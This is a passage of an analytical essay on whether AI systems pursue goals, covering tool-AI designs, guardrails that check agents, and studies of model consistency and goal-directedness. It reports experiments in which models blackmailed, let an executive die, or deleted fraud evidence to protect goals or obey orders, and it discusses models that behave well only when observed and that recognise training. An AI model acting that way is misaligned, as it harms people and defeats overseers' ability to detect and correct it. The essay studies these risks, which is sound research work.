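He borrowed a commenter's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

The example shows how a badly specified adviser could become a manipulator. But a designer could avoid choosing explanations based on how they affect readers, for instance by always displaying a list of expected costs, benefits and risks in the same format. Readers would understand some of these lists poorly, so they would have to take some advice on trust or go without it.

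### Many services in place of one mind

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded service. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence. In his main example, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job starts with one text and ends with another. If developers train the system for quality and efficiency, the training doesn't reward it for spending computation on anything beyond the translation, such as the state of the world next year.

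Developing new services would itself be a service. Some systems would suggest designs, and others would test, monitor and upgrade them. AI could greatly accelerate AI research this way without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler expects this world to contain agents, but as one class of product. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to counter the usual argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a very intelligent system can have the goal of finishing one small task.

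Drexler's approach to advice partly answers Yudkowsky. Suppose developers train a medical planner on how patients fare after doctors read its recommendations. The planner scores better when doctors follow its good plans, so training favours persuasive wording. If developers instead train it to predict how a patient would fare given each treatment, training doesn't reward it for influencing the doctor's choice. Drexler accepts that competition might still favour appealing messages, since clients choose their advisers.

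The boundaries are harder to see when a customer wants something like a profitable company. A planning service could send decisions to a purchasing service, and an accounting service could send the results back. The combination might steer towards profit even if none of its parts did. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His model fits the way companies sell AI more closely than the way they build it. Customers buy translation, search and programming as separate services, but the same general-purpose model may provide all of them.

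### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed design for a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI system needs all three to cause most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

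Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when the evidence doesn't require it to. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily. This definition is broader than the one used here, because even a program with that preference isn't trying to bring anything about.

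The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. The world model doesn't settle on a single theory. It gives each one a weight that depends on how short the theory is and how well it explains the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the inference machine averages over the theories:

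probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability of the answer under that theory)

Suppose the operators of a power grid ask whether switching off a line for repairs would cause a blackout. Two theories could explain last month's faults. The theory that some sensors are broken takes 20 bits to state. The theory that a second line is overloaded takes 23 bits, so it starts with an eighth of the sensor theory's weight. But the recorded faults would have a probability of 0.4 if the line were overloaded, and only 0.1 if the sensors were broken. Multiplying each theory's starting weight by the probability of the faults under that theory gives a ratio of 8 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.4, so the sensor theory ends up with 2/3 of the weight and the overload theory with 1/3.

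If the sensors are broken, switching off the line has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout. If the second line is overloaded, the chance is 40 per cent. The inference machine weights these figures by the probability of each theory and answers 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 40, or 14 per cent. A system that adopted the more likely theory would answer 1 per cent, which is the kind of overconfidence that led the two nuclear advisers to war.

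There are too many theories to add up, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. A Go program can practise on games it generates from the rules, and the inference machine could similarly practise on cases that the world model generates. More computing power would bring the machine closer to the right probabilities. The proposed training methods include generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to their scores, whereas ordinary reward-maximising training can settle on one high-scoring candidate and drop its rivals.

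Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns to predict what people write. If the training data contain the sentence "the bridge is safe", Scientist AI would take as fact only that somebody wrote it. The writer may have written it because the bridge is safe, or because they wanted to sell the bridge.

### Why it should not choose answers for their effects

Training would use fixed data and change only the system's own parameters. Nothing that happened in the world after an answer would affect the answer's score, so the system could not learn that some answers have rewarding consequences. In theory, every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on how people would react to it. Contradictory questions have no correct probability, so the system should refuse them. It would also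 keep no memory between questions.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder case. A published forecast that a candidate will win an election might help that candidate win. If a forecast of defeat would also come true once published, a predictor could choose between two accurate answers and so decide the election. Bengio and colleagues would ask the predictor what would happen if nobody acted on its answer, for instance because the operators deleted it immediately. A second copy of the predictor could then estimate whether showing people the answer would do harm.

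A theory could also explain the data well while containing a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer, and that ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. The researchers acknowledge that this threat needs more research. The length penalty seems less helpful against an agenda that develops inside the neural network and appears in no stated theory. In that case, the protection comes mainly from limited computation, and nobody knows how strong that pressure would be.

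The guarantee of a single correct answer also depends on perfect training, which no real system will have. With imperfect training, the world model might miss entire families of good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this problem to somebody with poor eyesight trying to find all the world's mountains using only an altimeter. When they wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised subjects, with short theories and networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

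LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI. Its more recent overview describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. Feedback about later outcomes must not enter training, a rule the overview calls "consequence invariance". In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Those tests are important because the arguments for the design give little evidence of how well it would compete with a leading language model.

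### Checking what an agent proposes

Even if companies continue to build agents, Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by checking each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. If the rule for the power grid were "do not cause a blackout" and the limit were 5 per cent, the guardrail would block the line repair because its probability of violating the rule is 14 per cent, whereas a system that adopted only the sensor theory would have allowed it.

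The grid manager would be harder for a guardrail to catch. It schedules maintenance so that no crew can run a station by hand, but each appointment could look routine. The guardrail would have to predict the combined effect of the appointments, perhaps months ahead. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and they say more research must establish whether it would be safe against an agent that hides its goals. The requirement also means that somebody has to develop non-agentic AI about as fast as others develop agents. As a short-term substitute, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models, which they consider less trustworthy because those models learned by imitating people.

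### Why agents might win

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in the market because customers want to be taken to their destination, not just given excellent advice about the route. Human approval also takes time. If a person's check takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, speeding up everything else can never make the system more than twice as fast.

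People also become less useful as checkers when machines improve. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

These are strong reasons to take people out of decisions, but a machine can run without supervision and still have no goals, like the forecaster in the first section.

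Gwern's second argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog, and will improve faster if it can choose to see more cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A robot arm that moves at random may never grip anything, so another program might not learn to grip even from an enormous record of its movements. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool and sometimes do better. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out safety.

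Many of the "actions" in Gwern's argument are also small, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine or how long to keep computing. A program can do these things without trying to change anything outside itself. Scientist AI could get some of the same benefit by suggesting the experiments that would best distinguish between its theories and letting people run them. For the power grid, a useful experiment would give different results depending on whether the sensors are broken or the line is overloaded. Bengio and colleagues admit that even with this approach, they would have to prevent the system from tampering with its sources of information.

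Language models also complicate the argument. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which suggests that a program can become very capable without choosing its data. But Gwern argues that a program that predicts this text well has also learned to imitate agents, because people wrote it and people are agents.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A programmer can turn a good predictor into an agent with little work. The programmer describes a goal and the current situation, then asks the predictor what a capable agent would do next. Other software carries out the predicted action and adds the result to the next question. Repeating this produces a system that pursues the goal as circumstances change, without any change to the predictor.

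Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could build a goal-directed system around Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident, and they propose relying on guardrails, security and laws to stop this. The predictor's lack of memory would not prevent it, because the surrounding software would keep the record. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a model has no goals even though a product built on it pursues one.

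A tool AI might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The AI itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. It could recommend this without any interest in its own power. The owner could rule out such plans in advance, but would then have to accept a worse one.

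### Agency that nobody intended

Developers might also train an agent by mistake. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an oracle that learns to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions. It would score better if the world were easier to predict, so training could favour answers that make people more predictable. Training on fixed data, as they propose, should prevent this, but they warn that some of the danger could return when users ask for plans. A system that generates plans with a high chance of success may behave much like one that maximises a reward, and its plans may include harmful steps such as acquiring resources.

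Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, is a more direct route to goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues do not consider a language model goal-directed when it has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, which gives it some goal-directedness. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if people want docile tools.

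That seems likely for behaviour within a task. A system that tries another method when the first one fails will complete more tasks, so training should favour persistence. It is less clear what goals, if any, the system would have after the task ended, and the coherence arguments in the previous section do not settle this.

A system with an unwanted goal could be especially hard to correct if it could tell when it was in training, because it might behave well only then. Researchers at LawZero tested a related ability in language models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, either by switching part of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could do this, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.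 Developers have used the switching-off method in training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might in principle recognise training by how its internal activity changes. The experiment does not show that any model uses this clue or has a reason to.

### What the market shows

As of late 2026, the leading laboratories sell their models as agents, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gwern's economic prediction has held up much better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would consist of tools by default. Drexler's prediction has partly held up too, since he always expected some AI products to be agents.

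Science is moving in the same direction. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes "AI Scientists" connected to automated laboratories. Despite the similar name, they work very differently from Scientist AI. They generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them without needing a person, process the results and start again.

AI agents are still better at some parts of research than others. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents handled all the engineering by themselves but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample,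 and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the result is consistent with the market, where agents first took over work whose success is easy to check.

None of this shows that the agents have lasting goals of their own. A coding agent may spend a day trying one method after another to repair a program, and the same model may write a wedding speech the next morning. Customers pay for an agent that does what they asked and then stops, and they would consider it defective if it returned to yesterday's program without permission. The market therefore rewards the pursuit of a user's goal and discourages any visible goal that outlasts the task. It is much less effective against hidden goals, because a system could satisfy every customer while waiting for an opportunity to do something else.

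Longer tasks also make the distinction harder to see. Unlike "fix this bug", the instruction "keep the electricity networks running" has no end point. An agent given that instruction has a reason to care about next year's fuel supply, and perhaps about anyone who might switch it off, even though the goal came entirely from its operators. If they withdrew the instruction, an agent that was only carrying out their wishes would stop, whereas one that had adopted the goal as its own would keep going.

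## Do today's models pursue goals?

An agent that does its job well reveals little about its goals, but its mistakes may reveal more. If an AI that manages a power grid wants to stay in control, its mistakes in scheduling maintenance should tend to make it harder to replace. If it is merely unreliable, its mistakes should show no such pattern. For example, it might leave a power station without a crew on Monday and send two crews there on Tuesday.

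In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks repeatedly and measured how much the mistakes varied. The title comes from an essay by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who called humans a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and doubted that smarter machines would be any different. The paper concludes that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue an unwanted goal consistently. Its measurements are useful but support that conclusion only weakly.

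### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. It may show two kilograms too many every time, or it may show a different weight each time someone steps on it. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

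A model with an error-incoherence of 0 makes the same mistakes on every attempt. When the value is near 1, almost all of the error comes from differences between attempts.

We can work this out for a question with two possible answers, A and B, where A is right. We can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). The squared error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, so choosing B gives (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and choosing A gives 0.

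A model that always chooses B has an error of 2. Its average answer is also (0, 1), so no attempt differs from the average, the variance is 0, and all the error is bias. A model that chooses A half the time has an average error of 1. Its average answer is (½, ½), which gives a squared bias of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Each attempt is also a squared distance of ½ from that average, so variance makes up the other half of the error. The last row of this table adds a model that is right nine times out of ten:

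| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The best of these models has the highest error-incoherence. On a single question with two possible answers, the measure equals the share of attempts that are right. This isn't true when there are more possible answers or when researchers combine many questions, but a high value never means that a model makes many mistakes, because the measure only describes the mistakes it still makes.

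### What the models did

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on difficult science and MMLU on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models worked as agents that repaired faults in real software, and automatic tests checked the repairs. Other questions covered safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at nearly every question or repair. On the multiple-choice tests, they also let the commercial models give a probability for each answer, so that a model could express doubt rather than guess.

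Their clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the work, for every model and every kind of task. They measured length by how long a model reasoned about a question, or by how many actions it took to make a repair. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different reply almost every time.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. The researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent, so differences in difficulty between questions can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because some questions may have one answer that a short argument supports and several that only a long argument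 could make plausible.

A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stays the same. But averaging is of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as shutting down a power station can't be repeated and averaged.

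### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and compared models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy groups but less consistent on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy.

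The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's summary emphasises the settings in which larger models did worse. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. In a revised blog post, the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is fair.

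Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small neural networks to copy the steps of an ordinary optimisation program as it moved towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The networks then had to find the lowest point on their own. Larger networks ended up closer to it, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

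The LessWrong critique replies that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, and that nothing suggests they were aiming at some other point. This seems right, since a consistent error can come from a lack of skill, as when a child trying to make a basket always throws the ball short.

The paper's remaining evidence on size is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Five people ranked 60 animals, machines, people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. A large company can still do far more damage than an ant, even though someone might reasonably think the company less coherent.

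### The step to industrial accidents

In the researchers' blog post, an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Predicting accidents like this from the measurements requires assuming that bias on a test is a good stand-in for pursuing an unwanted goal, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Hägele and colleagues measured bias relative to the right answer to each question, and a hidden goal need not affect how a model answers. The grid manager could answer every chemistry question correctly and still plan to keep its operators out. A co-author replied in the LessWrong discussion that a deceptive system would count as biased, because it would keep producing an outcome that people didn't want. That is true if the test gives the system a reason to act on its goal, but a system that behaves well whenever it might be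 observed will show no bias. The researchers acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden objectives, since it needs a target that they can define in advance.

A system can also pursue one goal in many ways. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the best strategy in a competitive game is often to randomise, as a poker player does when deciding whether to bluff. If the grid manager hid faults at different stations every night, a researcher would find a lot of variance in its maintenance schedules but none in whether anyone had managed to replace it.

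The LessWrong critique also objects that a model's errors can be mostly variance even when the total error is tiny. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and questions why that ratio should reassure anyone. One of the researchers replied that such a model would be much safer than one with mostly systematic errors, because its unwanted goals would differ from one copy to another and from one moment to the next. This is a good reply to the fear that thousands of copies might work together, but it is less reassuring about a single agent on a long task, which might choose a harmful plan by chance and then carry it out competently. Another researcher accepted that consistency within one attempt is a separate matter they had not studied, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

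The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from one internal state to the next as it writes, and almost none of the possible systems that do this steadily optimise a fixed goal. The critique answers that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces models that do. The author agreed and said that this was the point, since developers have to work for every property they want. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* had already argued that developers are working for coherence, because incoherent systems would struggle in the market as well as in a takeover. The author answered similar criticism by saying that companies try to reduce the total error and don't care how it divides into bias and variance. If so, nobody can predict the division from commercial pressure alone,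 and it is worth measuring.

A modest version of the inference still holds. If training made models very good at reaching outcomes in general but gave them the wrong outcome to pursue, they should fail competently and in the same way each time, like the agent that kept running to the coin's old location. Scattered failures are some evidence that this has not happened. One participant who defended the paper's relevance still thought it would be better calibrated to call the evidence extremely weak.

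Scattered failures may not all have the same cause, either. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, describes agents that lose track of an early instruction, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have everything they need but weigh it badly. For example, a grid agent might read on its first day that engineers are working on a power line, then switch the line on a week later. Any of the three failures could explain this. The post suggests repeating the warning just before the decision. If the agent then leaves the line off, it had probably lost track of the warning. The post predicts that most of the inconsistency comes from agents losing track of earlier information, but reports no experiments.

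### Newer models

The models in the paper date from 2025, and later studies have measured consistency in other ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 191 tasks in general assistance and customer service. Models still often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 50 tasks, each repeated five times. Of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Results on most tasks hardly varied, so the unreliability was concentrated in a few.

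These results fit Hägele and colleagues' conclusion that greater ability doesn't automatically bring consistency. But some errors are highly consistent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and graders marked 52 of them wrong. About 30 per cent of those 52 answers were correct but differently worded, which leaves about 36 real mistakes. The number is high partly because the researchers defined hard questions as those that most attempts got wrong.

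Newer agents' failures within a single attempt also seem to be correlated. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that use computers and checks several parts of each result. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 28.7 per cent of tasks, compared with the 13.8 per cent expected if it failed each check independently, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a similar pattern. *CLASHarness* suggests that the agents tend to misunderstand whole tasks rather than slip on isolated details. An agent with an unwanted goal might also produce such clusters, but misunderstanding is enough to explain them.

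Even a strong bias can have nothing to do with a goal. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that several older models consistently predicted that scientific advances would become public later than they did, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. These errors don't suggest that the models were trying to delay science, so researchers need more direct evidence than a bias to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal.

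### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify the intentional stance in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a particular goal.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of ½. The usual score for such a prediction is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so this observer scores ln(0.5) = −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but is only moderately good at getting it predicts the right direction with a probability of 0.8, and scores on average:

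0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random. A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's position.

To use this measure, researchers have to decide which outcomes the system might be pursuing. If they include its own actions, any perfectly predictable system gets the highest score, just as even a rock maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If researchers leave out an outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Someone who measured the grid manager only by the number of blackouts would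 miss its goal concerning who controls the networks.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that the same behaviour can fit many slightly different goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Changing the food could distinguish between these goals, but there are always finer distinctions, and nobody can test them all outside a toy example. Other agents make the problem worse. With two mice in the corridor, the best move for each may depend on what the other expects it to do, and the calculations soon become impractical.

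A different problem is that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

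In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with an imprecise ruler. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and that the model could reach 17 by making full use of its measuring ability. If it reaches 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or one half. The researchers estimate measuring ability separately by asking the same model only to measure a block.

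Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouragement in the instructions helped only somewhat. These models were weak by today's standards, and later ones may make much better use of their abilities. But the experiment shows that a model can have the skills to reach a goal without fully applying them, which a simple performance test would miss.

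Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model that had to cross a grid to a target square. The researchers could reconstruct a rough map from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the target, and its moves mostly made sense given that map. When the model reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less about the map and more about the next move. The fit between the model's internal state and its moves is better evidence of pursuit than behaviour alone. But as with the mouse and the tower, the researchers knew which goal to look for, and in the language-model experiments they had also supplied it.

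### Consistent preferences

If models had goals of their own, their preferences when nobody has given them a task might reveal those goals. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested how well a single utility function could explain the choices. It explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader's customer. These results and the finding that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors can both be true, because a model can favour one outcome over another in a stable proportion of attempts and still vary from attempt to attempt.

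It is less certain that the choices reflect stable preferences. A model that must choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no preference, and its answer may then depend on the wording or order of the options. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with the format of the question. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes the noise from option order but not from other sources.

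A model's preferences count as goals in the sense used here only if the model also acts on them. Stable rankings would give a risk analyst some idea of what a model might pursue if it became a planner, but they are weak evidence that it is pursuing anything now.

### Blackmail and role-play

The experiments most like the grid manager story come from Anthropic. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at fictional companies. Rivasseau (2026) summarises the results in *I must delete the evidence*. A model might learn from the emails that another system with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing direction. In many cases it acted to protect its original goal, sometimes by blackmail. In an extreme scenario that Lynch and colleagues called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model often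 let the executive die.

This is roughly the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Critics reply that the models were playing a role. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of fiction, where a machine that reads about its own replacement and then about an executive's secret is very likely to use the secret. On this view, the model recognised the story and continued it, and had no goal of avoiding replacement.

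Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This is evidence against the simple version of the objection, in which the model recognises that it is in a test and plays along. A stronger version is that models fall into roles without recognising that they are doing so. In that case, the experiments show what a model does when its situation resembles a certain kind of story. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary work, where the emails don't lead so neatly to one dramatic choice.

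Role-play is only partly reassuring, because a model playing a role would still send a real threat if it had access to real email. But it might drop the whole plan as soon as the conversation changed, whereas a system with a lasting goal would look for another way to reach it after people blocked the first, even in situations that don't resemble a story.

Rivasseau's own experiment, from January 2026, tested what models do when the harmful goal comes from their employer. An agent at a fictional bank monitors staff messages, under instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. It reads that an employee has found evidence of fraud, has gone to the basement to meet the chief executive, and is now bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive then orders the agent to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran 16 models ten times each and classified the replies by hand.

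The agent deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 attempts. In 85 attempts, it also reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence before it complied. Seven models deleted evidence every time, so their error-incoherence was 0 if we treat deleting as the wrong answer. Four models never deleted anything, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten attempts. GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, deleted evidence in all ten.

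All the models read the same story, so the story alone can't explain what they did. Presumably only some had learned in training to refuse such orders. One scenario with ten attempts per model can't show how common either response would be elsewhere, but it shows that failures can be perfectly consistent when the instructions direct a model towards harm. Hägele and colleagues allow for this case, warning that as variance falls in more capable systems, badly chosen goals could come to cause most of their errors.

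The bank's agents got their goal from the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether any would have kept protecting the bank once the instructions were gone. Developers have looked for goals that last. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had found little evidence of hidden goals or of systematic, coherent deception in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, although the models sometimes took drastic steps to preserve themselves in contrived tests. This is some evidence that those two models had no lasting plan of their own, but it is weaker evidence about later systems, which work for much longer without supervision and may be better at recognising tests.

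## How could an AI without goals cause a catastrophe through misuse or error?

A model with no lasting plan of its own could still help cause a catastrophe. Someone else might supply the plan, or people might act on incorrect output from the model.

### When people supply the plan

Carlsmith's argument concerns a single AI system that has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A disaster may also be possible if the system has only the capability and the people using it supply the planning and strategic awareness.

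In a well-known story, a system that runs a paperclip factory wants as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything into paperclips, including people. In a variant, the system is just as good at running factories but makes no long-term plans and doesn't know what would follow from controlling people. Its owner understands this and does the planning. She decides which rivals to ruin and when to lie low, breaks her plan into jobs the system can do, and hides its work from regulators. As her reach grows, she runs more copies, until nobody can remove her or nobody else is left alive. Everyone else has then lost control of their future as completely as if a machine had taken it.

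A more realistic owner would be a state intelligence agency with a system that excels at hacking and persuasion. Its officers could direct the system to break into foreign governments' networks and make those governments dependent on services that only the agency provides. People and software already divided the work this way in the Stuxnet attack. People spent years planning it, and a computer worm then sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

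This argument was partly about timing. If AI becomes capable well before it can plan, the danger from misuse comes first. That order looked more likely before companies sold agents that can work for a day without help. In 2026, an aspiring tyrant could delegate some of the planning too. The system would then be an obedient agent rather than a tool, but it would still be pursuing the tyrant's aim.

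The hardest part of the plan is making the power permanent. Rulers die, and they have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert or rebel. AI that replaced these soldiers and officials would remove an important check. But if the system lacked strategic awareness, its owner would have to notice every threat herself, and she could direct only as many copies as she had attention for.

Under the definition used here, the owner and her system together are an agent, so the story confirms Carlsmith's view. It still matters whether the owner or the system has the aim, because a human's plan may be easier to detect. The owner has to give instructions, pay people and buy equipment, which leaves traces that police know how to follow, and an accomplice may inform on her. A system with a hidden aim might need no accomplices and leave no messages to intercept. The difference is smaller when the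 owner is a government, because the police may work for it.

### The power that superintelligence would confer

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or machines wield it. ASI here means AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He considers the usual focus on rogue AI a mistake, partly because people who find a machine rebellion implausible then dismiss the whole risk.

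Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus and help release it. Some leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, were trying to start an apocalypse. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, far fewer than its leaders wanted. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they usually lack.

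The AI might refuse dangerous requests, as today's commercial models are trained to do. Nielsen considers this protection unstable. Armed forces and open-source developers may disagree with companies about which requests are too dangerous to answer, and other people can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that such retraining cost only a few hundred dollars for one openly available model. Nielsen also thinks that withholding dangerous truths is a less clear target for developers than building a system that understands reality, because they must first agree on which truths are dangerous.

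The example draws on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity, or of killing more than 90 per cent of people. If there is, AI that speeds up science might find it in years instead of centuries.

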